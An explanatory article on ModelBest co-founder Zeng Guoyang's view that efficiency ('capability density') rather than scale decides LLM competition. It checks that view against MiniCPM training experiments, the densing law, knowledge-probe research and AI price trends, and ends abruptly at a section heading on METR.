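# Zeng Guoyang and ModelBest on efficiency versus scale in large language models

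## Who Zeng Guoyang is and what he has said

Zeng Guoyang (曾国洋), born in 1998, is a Chinese engineer who co-founded ModelBest (面壁智能) and is its chief technology officer. The Beijing company builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It specialises in small models that run inside a phone or a car instead of in a data centre. The view associated with Zeng, which suits that business, is that competition in large models depends more on how efficiently companies train and run them than on how big the models are.

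### Size, cost and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A "2B" model has two billion parameters.

Training sets those numbers. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, and it takes computation every time someone asks a question. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token and inference about two, so a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly ten times the computation to run. It also needs ten times the memory. At the common 16 bits per parameter, a 2B model takes up about 4 gigabytes and a 100B model about 200, which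 is more memory than any phone has.

Companies pay for size anyway because size works, and fairly predictably. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as it grows. Given enough training text, they found that

L = (N_c / N)^α

where L is the model's error in guessing the next token, N is the number of parameters, and N_c and α are constants fitted to experiments. They put α at about 0.076, which means that ten times the parameters cut the error by about 16 percent. That is not much for the money, but a company can plan a budget around it.

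The constants describe only one way of building models, though, and a team with cleaner text or a better training schedule will get different ones. This leaves room for an argument about efficiency, which has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that efficiency matters as well as size. It is hard to imagine an AI company disagreeing, since any of them would take the same model for less money. The strong form is that efficiency decides which company wins, so that one with better methods and few chips beats one with ordinary methods and many chips. This could easily be false. Zeng has said things that fit both forms.

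### From Tsinghua to ModelBest

Zeng taught himself to program at eight and won a gold medal in the informatics olympiad, which got him into Tsinghua University in Beijing without the usual entrance exam. In his second year, before large language models existed, he joined the natural language processing lab and studied under Liu Zhiyuan. One early project was a system that predicted criminal charges, and Zeng recalls that it began to output a prison sentence for him when he had typed only his name. He told this story in an interview with the technology outlet 36Kr, which ran on NetEase (网易) as *专访面壁智能CTO曾国洋* (2026).

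GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, changed his direction. He told Global Times reporters 杨, 胡 and 王 in June 2024, in *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋*, that he registered for an account straight away and felt that a major breakthrough was near. In 2019 he and his colleagues had thought there was basically no great gap between their field in China and abroad. GPT-3 shook that confidence and helped persuade Liu, Zeng and others to build a Chinese large model at the end of 2020.

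The result was CPM-1, with two billion parameters. Zeng's team had to gather the training text itself. No machine room in the country could support the job, so the team worked with Tsinghua's high-performance computing group on everything from racking the machines to wiring the network. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence backed the project. Zeng handled the engineering, which meant the training software, scheduling computing power and getting the model to run. He decided against a public launch because he worried about what a model that could really talk might generate. Instead, the team showed it at an academy party on one laptop connected to a television, and people crowded round to put their own names into stories and see what happened.

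Chinese outlets usually call CPM-1 the country's first large language model, and DoNews' *面壁智能CTO曾国洋获评2026年度AI人物* (2026) credits Zeng with leading its training. KrASIA's *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones* is more careful, calling him "an engineering lead" who helped train a model that others have described as China's first.

Sources also disagree about when ModelBest began. 杨 and colleagues, who count Zeng as one of three core founders, give 2021, while KrASIA and a 2026 feature in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”*, give August 2022. The earlier date may mark when the founders started working together and the later one when they registered a company, since they ran an open-source community, OpenBMB, before the firm formally existed. Li Dahai, formerly chief technology officer of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, became chief executive, and Liu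 became chief scientist. Zeng was chief technology officer by the age of 24. In June 2024 he was in charge of all model development, and the team had grown from fewer than ten people at the start of 2023 to more than a hundred. He was still chief technology officer on July 19, 2026, when DoNews reported that a national AI gala had named him one of its ten AI people of the year.

ModelBest first built models for the cloud, some with tens of billions of parameters and some with over a hundred billion. Zeng told 北京青年报 that this burned money and that nobody could see a clear way to earn it back. In the second half of 2023 the company turned to on-device models. While preparing its fourth generation of models, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter version only to test its methods. The results were so good that the company released it in early 2024 as MiniCPM, the first of a family of small models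 whose parameters anyone can download.

Zeng often says that this 2B model matched or beat foreign 8B models, but he is inconsistent about which ones. In one 2026 interview he named Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral, and in another he named models from Google and Mistral. Meta did not release an 8B Llama until April 2024, two months after the first MiniCPM, and Mistral's small model at the time had about seven billion parameters. The claim may well be true once the names and numbers are corrected, but the MiniCPM papers are a better source for checking it than his recollections.

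ModelBest drew wider attention through a scandal in the spring of 2024, when three Stanford students released its MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 model under another name. Users on the code-sharing site GitHub alerted the company. Zeng says the proof was an ability that ModelBest had not yet announced. It had trained its model to read a set of bamboo manuscripts from the Warring States period, using data that only Tsinghua held. The students apologised by email and took down their code. Zeng still sounds annoyed that the copy had more downloads than the original.

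The affair prompted the Global Times interview, in which reporters asked whether China had now overtaken the United States. Zeng would not say that it had, and described the two countries as chasing each other, with important results coming from both. He did not mention the efficiency view in his answers. Liu did discuss a kind of efficiency in the same article, complaining that Chinese companies were wasting effort by repeatedly building the same foundation models. Liu called for a "lithography machine" for large models, meaning a platform that would automate the groundwork.

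### The argument in his own words

Zeng himself argued for his position in interviews in July 2026, which were published in edited form. 36Kr says he seldom appears in the media. He also co-wrote the MiniCPM papers, but with so many others that readers can't tell from the papers which ideas are his.

Zeng gives his fullest explanation in 网易's *年度AI人物* (2026), an interview by the business outlet Huashang Taolüe that NetEase carried on July 20. Asked for ModelBest's greatest technical strength, he picks "knowledge density". He says the team's experiments after ChatGPT appeared gradually showed that a model's real intelligence depends on how much intelligence each part of it holds, as well as on its parameter count. He compares model builders, who learn to get more ability out of the same number of parameters, to chipmakers, who use finer manufacturing processes to fit more transistors onto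 the same area. He says many people think bigger is simply better, and he answers them with the example of ENIAC, the early American computer, which took up six rooms and was slower than a present-day phone.

This is the weak form of the claim, that density matters as well as parameter count. The ENIAC comparison also supports only this form, because it compares an old machine with a new one. Today's fastest computers still fill large halls and are faster than any phone. Liu, quoted by 36Kr, uses the same history to make a more modest point, that supercomputers, cloud computing and personal devices have always coexisted and that AI will follow the same pattern.

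Zeng says that OpenAI's scaling law was one curve, but that his team found many, one for each level of technique, and that the difference in slope shows how advanced the technique is. To evaluate a new model, the team trains models of several sizes with one fixed method, draws a curve through their results, and reads off how large a model made by that method would have to be to do as well as the new one. He says ModelBest's current 1B model does better than models of more than 100B from a few years ago.

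ModelBest's researchers call the size read off the ruler a model's effective parameters. Dividing it by the real parameter count gives the capability density, which would be over 100 for Zeng's 1B example. He does not say which older models he has in mind or on what tests. Even if the figure is right, it measures ability per parameter, which is only one kind of efficiency. A developer can improve a 1B model by training it on far more text, which takes more computation, so a model that takes little computation to run may still have needed many chips to train.

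The definition of density raises a second difficulty. Effective parameters equal density times actual parameters, so a company can raise them by increasing either density or model size. Suppose a small firm builds a 2B model with a density of 4, which performs like an 8B reference model. A rival with half the density and a 100B model matches a 200B reference model and wins easily. For density to decide the winner, either companies must differ more in density than in size, or something must stop the rival from building at 100B. Zeng's remark about slopes, if he means it literally, further weakens the strong form of the claim. On a steeper curve, error falls faster as parameters are added, so the better technique would be worth most to whoever can afford the largest model.

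He gives another example, which the company calls the "model wind tunnel". Aircraft makers use wind tunnels to learn how a plane will behave before its first flight. Similarly, ModelBest runs many experiments on very small models to predict how the full-sized one will turn out before paying to train it. This is useful for a company with little computing power, which can afford fewer failed runs than its rivals.

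The interview with 36Kr, published a week earlier, focuses more on where density comes from. Zeng says it comes from data: "making models is making data." He requires every algorithm engineer to read through the training data personally, and the team checks more than a hundred datasets one at a time before training starts. He gives the example of a set of about twenty thousand examples for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Two of them had lost half a sentence in processing, which caused the finished model to break off in the middle of its replies. He is also keen to hand the work over to machines. ModelBest says AI wrote all of its training framework, ForgeTrain, and Zeng jokes that he is about to be out of a job.

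He came closest to the strong form on June 24, 2026, at an APEC business forum in Shenzhen for small and medium-sized companies. According to 中金在线's *面壁智能曾国洋出席APEC中小企业工商论坛，以「多快好省」加速大模型普惠创新* (2026), he said the logic of the industry had fundamentally changed, and that companies used to compete on parameters and scale but now compete on capability density and practical results. The article paraphrases the speech and reads like a company press release, so its writer may have broadened the claim. He gave a narrower argument in support, which is that as density rises, a given level of ability needs fewer parameters and less computing power. This helps small firms that cannot afford AI or do not trust an outside provider with their data, and it can be true even if the most capable models keep getting bigger. Zeng himself put it more mildly when he accepted his award in July, saying that progress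 comes from "not only" piling up computing power but even more from raising density.

Zeng's case is stronger on devices, because a phone or a car has a fixed amount of memory and power, which stops a rival from building a 100B model for it. His example is a parked car that watches for thieves. The model has to react before the thief has gone, while a cloud service can take its time and send a notification when it is done. He told 北京青年报 that on-device models also keep working when the network drops out and keep private documents on the owner's machine. With size capped, the denser model is the better product, and a competitor's larger data centre helps only to the extent that it can be used to train a better small model. Zeng does not extend this argument to the rest of the field. He told both 网易 and 北京青年报 that cloud and device models are partners, not opponents, and he grants that a company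 can simply add computing power in the cloud.

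## Training experiments with the MiniCPM models

ModelBest and Tsinghua have published much of how they build the MiniCPM models, so outsiders can check part of Zeng's case against experiments. The earliest experiments are in *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024). Zeng is one of the paper's 25 authors, but his part looks small. According to the paper's contribution note, he, Li Dahai, Liu Zhiyuan and two others "offered essential resources", while Shengding Hu led the project and wrote the text.

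### Cheap trials on tiny models

Before training the real model, the team looked for good settings on models up to 270 times smaller. This is the "wind tunnel" that Zeng describes in interviews. Two important settings are the learning rate, which controls how far the algorithm moves the parameters at each step, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each step.

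Settings that suit a tiny model usually don't suit a large one. Hu and colleagues addressed this with Tensor Programs, a method from Greg Yang and colleagues that rescales parts of a model according to its width and depth so that the best learning rate stays the same as the model grows. They searched for settings on a model with 9 million parameters, trained on 90 million tokens of text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, each trial took about one three-millionth of the computation of the final 2.4B run. They then tested learning rates on models from 0.04B to 0.5B parameters. The best rate stayed near 0.01 throughout, including in a check at 2.1B.

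For the batch size, they trained three tiny models at six sizes each and fitted the formula

batch size = 1.21 × 10^9 / L^6.24

where the batch size is in tokens and L is the model's error. An error of 2.5 gives about 4 million tokens, which is roughly what they used for the 2.4B model. The formula is a bit circular, since nobody knows the error until training is over. The team admits this and suggests estimating it from earlier runs.

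### A schedule that makes scaling tests cheaper

The learning rate also changes during training. Most developers at the time lowered it along a cosine curve, which requires choosing the length of the run in advance. When Hu and colleagues tried this on a 0.036B model, they got the lowest error only when the curve ended at the same time as training. The error halfway through a run is therefore a poor estimate of what training on half the text would achieve. To measure that, a lab has to train a new model with a shorter curve.

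Their alternative is the warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises quickly to its maximum, stays there for most of the run, and falls at the end. The error drops sharply during this last stage and ends up as low as in a cosine run of the same length, or lower. Decay over about 10 percent of the tokens was enough, but 2.5 percent was too short. The team can also go back to the model from before the decay and continue training it at the high rate.

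This reduces the compute needed to measure how error depends on the amount of text. Hu and colleagues measured six model sizes at six points each, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, adding a short decay each time. A cosine schedule would need six separate runs for each size, totaling 231 tokens per parameter. The new schedule needs one run of 60 plus six decays totaling 21, or 81 in all. The paper describes the improvement as going from quadratic to linear compute, which is a slight overstatement because the decays also get longer, but using almost two-thirds fewer training tokens is still a good result for a small lab.

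### How much text a small model can use

With a fixed training budget, a lab can afford a larger model or more text, but not both. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Hu and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to their own results:

L = C_N / N^α + C_D / D^β + L_0

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error from having too few parameters, the second is the error from having too little text, and L_0 is the error that remains however large both become. They then looked for the N and D that give the lowest error when 6 × N × D is fixed. On average, the best ratio was 192 tokens per parameter, almost ten times the Chinchilla figure.

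The figure of 192 tokens per parameter is somewhat uncertain, because their runs stopped at about 60 and they extrapolated from there. They also made a rough estimate of between 70 and 100 from Meta's published training curves for Llama 2. That is still far above 20, so the finding that the ratio should be higher than 20 seems more reliable than the exact figure.

A company that cares about running costs should train a smaller model for even longer. Hu and colleagues estimated that a 0.036B model could match a 0.17B one if it were trained with about four times as much computation. The smaller model would then use about a fifth as much computation for each answer.

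The same trade is easier to see with a made-up pair of models:

| | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 160 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 500 | 20 |
| Training operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^21 |
| Operations per generated token (2 × parameters) | 4 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^10 |

The small model takes 4.3 × 10^21 more operations to train than the large one, but 1.2 × 10^10 fewer to generate each token. If the two were equally good, the small model would use fewer operations overall after generating about 360 billion tokens. The assumption of equal quality is plausible, since DeepMind's 2022 formula predicts almost the same error for both models (about 2.15 and 2.16).

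An iPhone 15 Pro ran the first MiniCPM at 18 tokens a second, so one phone would need over 600 years to generate that many tokens, and a million phones would need just under six hours. The saving in this example goes mainly to cloud companies, because they pay for both training and running the model. When the model runs on a phone, ModelBest pays for the training and the phone's owner pays for the power. For a phone maker, the better argument for a smaller model is that the 8B model may not fit in memory.

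### The scores of 2024

Hu and colleagues used these methods to train two models, with 1.2B and 2.4B parameters (not counting the tables that turn words into numbers), on about 1.1 trillion tokens each. They reported these results in 2024, and all the models below are long out of date:

| Model | Average of 11 tests | English knowledge (MMLU) | Chinese knowledge (C-Eval) | Coding (HumanEval) | School maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) |
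|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-1.2B | 45.7 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | 52.3 | 53.5 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 36.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 | 62.7 | 46.1 | 27.4 | 33.1 | 41.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.2 | 60.8 | 42.6 | 38.4 | 47.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 41.5 | 54.7 | 37.3 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 37.9 |

So Zeng's claim that a 2B model matched foreign 8B ones holds up on the average score, but not for English knowledge or reasoning, where the larger models kept their lead. He may have had Google's Gemma-7B in mind, which has about 8.5 billion parameters despite its name. The team suspected that reasoning depends more on model size than knowledge does.

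The comparison also favours MiniCPM because its training included fine-tuning on questions and answers, while most of the larger models in the table were base models without it. MiniCPM's chat version had only a slim lead over chat versions of larger models, averaging 51.6 to Mistral's 50.9.

Much of the gain came from showing the model its best data late in training. Hu and colleagues saved their high-quality text and question-and-answer data for the decay stage, and compared this with a decay on ordinary text. After the same fine-tuning, the 2.4B model that had seen the better data during decay scored 52.6 on C-Eval, compared with 40.0 for the other version, and 42.3 on GSM8K, compared with 27.7. Doubling the fine-tuning on the 1.2B model instead did almost nothing, so the timing seems to matter. However, the added data included school textbooks with exercises and programming puzzles, so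 some of the improvement may have come from practice on questions much like those in the tests.

### MiniCPM4

The next major report, *MiniCPM4* (2025), came from the MiniCPM Team, a group of more than 80 people. Zeng is one of six people listed under "Supervision". The main model has 8B parameters, and the team worked on four parts of it.

The work on data is the best evidence for Zeng's remark that making models is making data. To test a batch of text, a lab would normally train a small model on it from scratch, which takes about 1,200 hours of GPU time. The MiniCPM team instead added the text near the end of a 1B model's training and checked whether its scores improved, which took 110 hours. They used the text that improved scores to train a simple filter, then ran it over FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. A small model trained on about 100 billion tokens of the filtered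 text averaged 45.9 on English tests, against 42.3 with unfiltered FineWeb and 44.6 with an existing filtered version. Since model size and amount of text were the same each time, the difference must come mostly from the data.

To save memory, the team retrained some smaller models so that each parameter takes one of only three values, which requires about 1.6 bits instead of 16. They started from a normally trained model and used 350 billion tokens for the conversion, about a tenth of the number used for Microsoft's comparable BitNet model. The 1B version, with half as many parameters as BitNet, averaged 56.0 against BitNet's 43.3. The 0.5B version did badly at maths, scoring 25.6 on GSM8K compared with 61.7 for Alibaba's uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B.

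Sparse attention speeds up work on long documents. In an ordinary model, each new token attends to every earlier one. MiniCPM4 divides the earlier text into blocks, scores them using averages over overlapping stretches of 32 tokens, and attends only to the highest-scoring blocks. It always includes the beginning of the document and the most recent text. In a document of 128,000 tokens, each token attends to about 6,000. Scoring still gets slower as documents grow, and accuracy drops slightly. A later version, MiniCPM4.1, scored 85.8 on a set of long-document tasks with sparse attention and 88.9 without it.

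The last part is the inference engine, the software that runs the model. It uses a tiny draft model to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks the guesses all at once. The team found that the draft model was wasting time on rare words, so they limited it to the most common quarter of the vocabulary, which covers 95 percent of ordinary text.

The main comparison is with Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of the same size. MiniCPM4 averaged 81.1 on eight tests and Qwen3-8B averaged 80.6, although Alibaba used 36 trillion training tokens and the MiniCPM team only 8 trillion. Each model won four tests, and MiniCPM4's lead depends entirely on the reasoning test BBH, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. Tying with 22 percent of the training text is still impressive, but that percentage leaves out the resources used to find and generate good data, which the report does not add up.

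On a Jetson AGX Orin, a chip for cars and robots, MiniCPM4 generated text about seven times as fast as Qwen3-8B when working with long documents, though the report's conclusion gives the speedup for long texts as five times. The speedup reflects the engine as well as the model, so running Qwen3-8B with better software might achieve some of the same gain. The speedup would also be smaller in a short chat, where sparse attention has little to skip.

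### MiniCPM5 and the comparison with GPT-4o

MiniCPM5-1B came out in May 2026. In *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 17.9 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B, with twice the parameters, scored 16.3, and the 0.8B version scored 10.5. MiniCPM5-1B also generated 31 times fewer tokens than Qwen3.5 2B on the tests. The token count matters as much as the model's size, because the cost of an answer is the cost per token times the number of tokens.

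Li Dahai has used this index to compare the 1B model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of 2024. The comparison strongly supports Zeng's view of density if a model that fits on any recent phone can really do what a data-centre model did two years earlier, but similar total scores can hide very different abilities. Part of the index tests factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers, and MiniCPM5-1B did well there by declining to answer most of the questions. Artificial Analysis rightly praises this as honest, but it doesn't help a user who wants the answer. GPT-4o also handles images and speech, while MiniCPM5-1B handles only text. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, so the comparison can't show how much denser the newer model is.

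The total also depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the larger MiniCPM5-2B 23 points on one version and 15 on the next, after changing the tests and their weights. A model that matches GPT-4o on one version may therefore not match it on another.

MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.5 billion parameters, followed in September 2026. Its developers at OpenBMB, who ran most of the 34 tests themselves, report an average of 53.9, against 51.1 for Qwen3.5-4B and 33.2 for LFM2.5-2.6B, the best rival of its size. The independent result from Artificial Analysis is closer, with 15 points for MiniCPM5-2B and an estimated 14 for Qwen3.5-4B. MiniCPM5-2B's score is the highest of any open-weight model under 4B and equals the estimate for Qwen3.5 9B.

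*MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* (eWeek, 2026) breaks down the developers' results. MiniCPM5-2B beat the larger Qwen3.5-4B on 20 tests and lost on 14. It won all five tests of code reasoning and all three of tool use, but lost all five of general knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if good training can teach a small model how to do things but can't give it much more room to store facts.

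The results on repairing real software are harder to explain. MiniCPM5-2B leads 46.4 to 33.6 on SWE-bench Verified but trails 14.4 to 28.2 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The training data may have resembled SWE-bench Verified too closely, or long, difficult tasks may require a bigger model.

These small models now take a lot of training. Fine-tuning used about 6 billion tokens for the 2024 models and 400 billion for MiniCPM5-2B. OpenBMB then trained 16 specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and distilled them into one. For the 1B model, OpenBMB says that reinforcement learning and distillation together added about 16 points on maths, code and following instructions. A company with few chips would struggle to copy this process.

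These experiments all support the claim that better methods improve the performance of a model of a given size. They don't show that a small model can match the strongest ones, and the scores suggest otherwise. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives 9 points to MiniCPM5-1B and 26 to MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a far larger model from the phone maker Xiaomi. The methods also aren't exclusive to small models. Hu and colleagues hoped theirs would help train large ones too, though they hadn't trained one. OpenBMB now gives away much of its training data along with the models, so a rival with more chips can use the same data to train a larger model.

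## Measuring efficiency across many models

The MiniCPM experiments show how much one team improved its own models. Zeng's view also depends on the broader claim that developers everywhere keep getting more ability out of each parameter. The main evidence for this is the densing law, which researchers from Tsinghua and ModelBest, including Zeng, published in a December 2024 preprint. They found that the highest capability density among open models was growing exponentially.

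*Nature Machine Intelligence* put a later version of the Densing Law paper on its cover in November 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, lists Xiao Chaojun as first author and Han Xu, Liu Zhiyuan and Sun Maosong as corresponding authors. Zeng has neither role, so the law is more the work of Liu's university group than his.

### From a test score to a density

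The preprint gives the formulas behind the comparison that Zeng describes in interviews. The team gave its small reference models a density of 1 by definition and then fitted two curves. One predicts a model's error L on the test questions from its parameters N and its training tokens D:

L = a / N^α + b / D^β

The other predicts the test score S from the error. It is S-shaped, because scores stay near the guessing level while the error is high, climb quickly as it falls, and flatten out near the top:

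S = c / (1 + e^(γ(L − l))) + d

The other letters are fitted constants. The team fitted the S-curve on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the curve predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters fairly well.

To measure someone else's model, they run both formulas backwards. Its score gives an error:

L = l + (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

With the amount of training text held at a fixed D₀, that error gives the model's effective parameters:

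N_eff = (a / (L − b / D₀^β))^(1/α)

Dividing N_eff by the real parameter count gives the density.

### A doubling every three and a half months

The preprint covers 29 open models and five benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for reasoning, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for coding. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's own MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reach about 3. The team drew a line through the record densities only:

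ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

ρ_max is the highest density so far, and t is the number of days since Llama's release. The fit gave A ≈ 0.0073, which means density doubles every 95 days, with an R² of 0.912, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

At that rate, developers could match today's 8B model with a 4B model after three and a half months and a 2B model after seven. Over a year the gain is 2^(12/3.5), or about 10.8-fold. Zeng claims that a 1B model now beats older models of more than 100B, an improvement that would take just under two years at this rate. But two years would also shrink the 8B model to about 69 million parameters, and it is hard to believe that a model that small could do everything an 8B model can.

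ModelBest has not always given the same doubling time:

| Stated doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Company statements in 2024, before the preprint | 2.8-fold |
| About 100 days | Preprint, 29 models | 12.5-fold |
| 3.5 months | Journal version, 51 models | 10.8-fold |

The three figures in the table are not comparable enough to show that progress sped up and then slowed down. The eight-month figure predates the published method, so it may rest on different models and tests. The other two share a method but cover different models and periods, and they differ by only about a week. The preprint does report an acceleration, from a doubling every 144 days before ChatGPT's release to one every 95 days afterwards, but that comparison uses only MMLU.

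### What could inflate the trend

Small measurement errors produce large errors in estimated density. With the exponent of 0.076 from OpenAI's original scaling law, a 5 percent drop in loss doubles a model's effective parameter count. A model that has seen a few of the test questions during training could therefore look much denser than it is.

The team tried to limit this by measuring only base models, before fine-tuning, when developers often use questions like those in the tests. They admit that many developers now mix such data into the main training run, and they leave the problem for later work. ModelBest is one of them, since it saved question-and-answer data for the last stage of training its 2024 models. The preprint also takes most scores from developers' own reports.

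Benchmarks measure density less reliably as models approach full marks. On an S-curve running from 0 to 100, going from 90 to 95 implies almost four times the drop in error that going from 50 to 55 does. The last few points on an old test can therefore raise a model's measured density a lot, and those points are the most likely to depend on leaked questions or mistakes in the answer key. "Densing Law of LLMs" acknowledges that researchers will have to keep replacing the tests. It gives no upper limit on density and says the trend should last a long time if investment continues.

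Using only the record holders also makes the trend look cleaner than it is. Records can't fall, so they rise fairly smoothly even when the underlying results are noisy. The best of fifty models will also usually beat the best of five, even if the typical model hasn't improved, and many more open models came out after 2023. The best model is still the relevant one for someone choosing today, so these problems cast more doubt on the exact rate of improvement than on its direction.

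A more serious problem for Zeng is how developers achieved the gains. The preprint credits mainly larger and better training sets, noting that Llama-1 used 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 used 15 trillion. For a model of the same size, that is almost eleven times as much training compute. Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked a later paper on the subject, complain that the reference models are tiny and made in-house. They also ask whether the law could simply result from developers using ever more compute to train small models. Density can't be used to answer this question, because it leaves out training compute. Some of the trend must reflect better methods, since filtered text beat unfiltered text in the MiniCPM experiments with size and quantity held equal. But the published doubling time doesn't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

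Two claims about the law also can't both be exactly true. According to Tsinghua University, the law's core hypothesis is that fully trained models made by the same process have the same density at every size. But the preprint suggests, much as Zeng does in interviews, that better techniques raise α, the slope of the scaling curve. If α rises by 5 percent, density grows with size, and a model 100 times larger is about 26 percent denser. The measurements don't settle the question. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the strongest open models at the time, was not among the densest, but the preprint attributes this to the difficulty of fully training such a large model.

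They also checked compressed models, including small versions of Llama and Gemma, and found that only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect that developers had trained the others too little after compressing them.

If the law is exactly right, density is a poor long-term advantage for any one company. A firm whose models are twice as dense as its best rival's is only three and a half months ahead. The preprint warns developers that a cheaper model of equal ability will probably appear within about three months of a release, which leaves little time to earn back the cost of training.

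### Skills and facts

The law averages over very different abilities, which may not all compress. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that reasoning compresses but factual knowledge doesn't. A model can learn a shorter way to solve an equation, but it can't deduce the year a small university opened, so it has to store that fact.

Li cites estimates that models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so storing each founding year takes roughly three to five parameters. By the same estimates, an 8B model can hold at most 16 to 29 billion bits of facts, while the 69-million-parameter model from the two-year projection can hold at most a quarter of a billion. The small model could match the large one's knowledge only if the large one left almost all of its capacity unused.

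To test the idea, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. The easiest cover facts such as the capital of Portugal, and many of the hardest cover the work of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, gaining about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

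If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, a model should score as well as one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points, so scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 models with known release dates, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top of the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.33, is about a quarter of the predicted rise.

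Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of this work and found it careless. Li's code set negative scores to zero although the paper said it didn't, and 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The paper had used the scores to estimate the size of closed models. Correcting these two faults lowered its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust either number. The current version of the paper no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative, and it gives sizes as wide ranges.

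The finding about time held under every check they tried, including separate adjustments for each developer and each model family. But they object to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because the law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts. That objection seems mostly fair. MMLU tests knowledge, but largely textbook knowledge, which appears repeatedly in training data. It is better to say that Li found a limit to the law, which is consistent with MiniCPM5-2B losing to a larger rival on every general-knowledge test.

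The limit matters more on a phone than in a data centre. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Li finds that the total number of parameters is a better predictor of how much such a model knows than the number used per token. Benjamin and Lawrence think the statistics exaggerate the difference, but they agree that a mixture with 600 billion total parameters behaves like an ordinary model of that size. A data centre can therefore run a model that stores many facts without much computation per answer. A phone has to fit every parameter into its memory, and a model that looks facts up online instead loses the advantage of working without a connection.

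### What the price of AI adds

A model that needs fewer parameters for the same work should also cost less to run. The preprint compares GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed better and cost $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop in 20 months. According to the preprint, prices fell faster than density rose because the software for running models had also improved.

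The research group Epoch AI has measured costs without using parameter counts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), dates the measured trend from 2023.

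A 13-fold fall each year means that costs halve every 3.2 months, close to the densing law's 3.5, but the cost of an answer also depends on chips, software, profit margins and how many tokens the model writes. If density alone cut costs 10.8-fold a year, everything else together would have cut them only 1.2-fold, which seems too little unless longer answers cancelled out some of the savings. Costs also didn't fall at the constant rate that a steady doubling of density would produce. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, which has little to do with density.

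Other estimates vary widely. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold, and cites other work that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in the posted prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell, so a customer who keeps buying the newest reasoning models may save nothing. Zhu and Epoch AI can both be right, since Epoch AI followed the cheapest model to reach each score and Zhu tracked the whole market.

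Zhu's check for contaminated benchmarks also casts doubt on the densing law. Removing the suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the headline figure. Density depends on the size of the gaps between models, and a stable ranking doesn't show that those gaps are accurate.

### The comparison with METR

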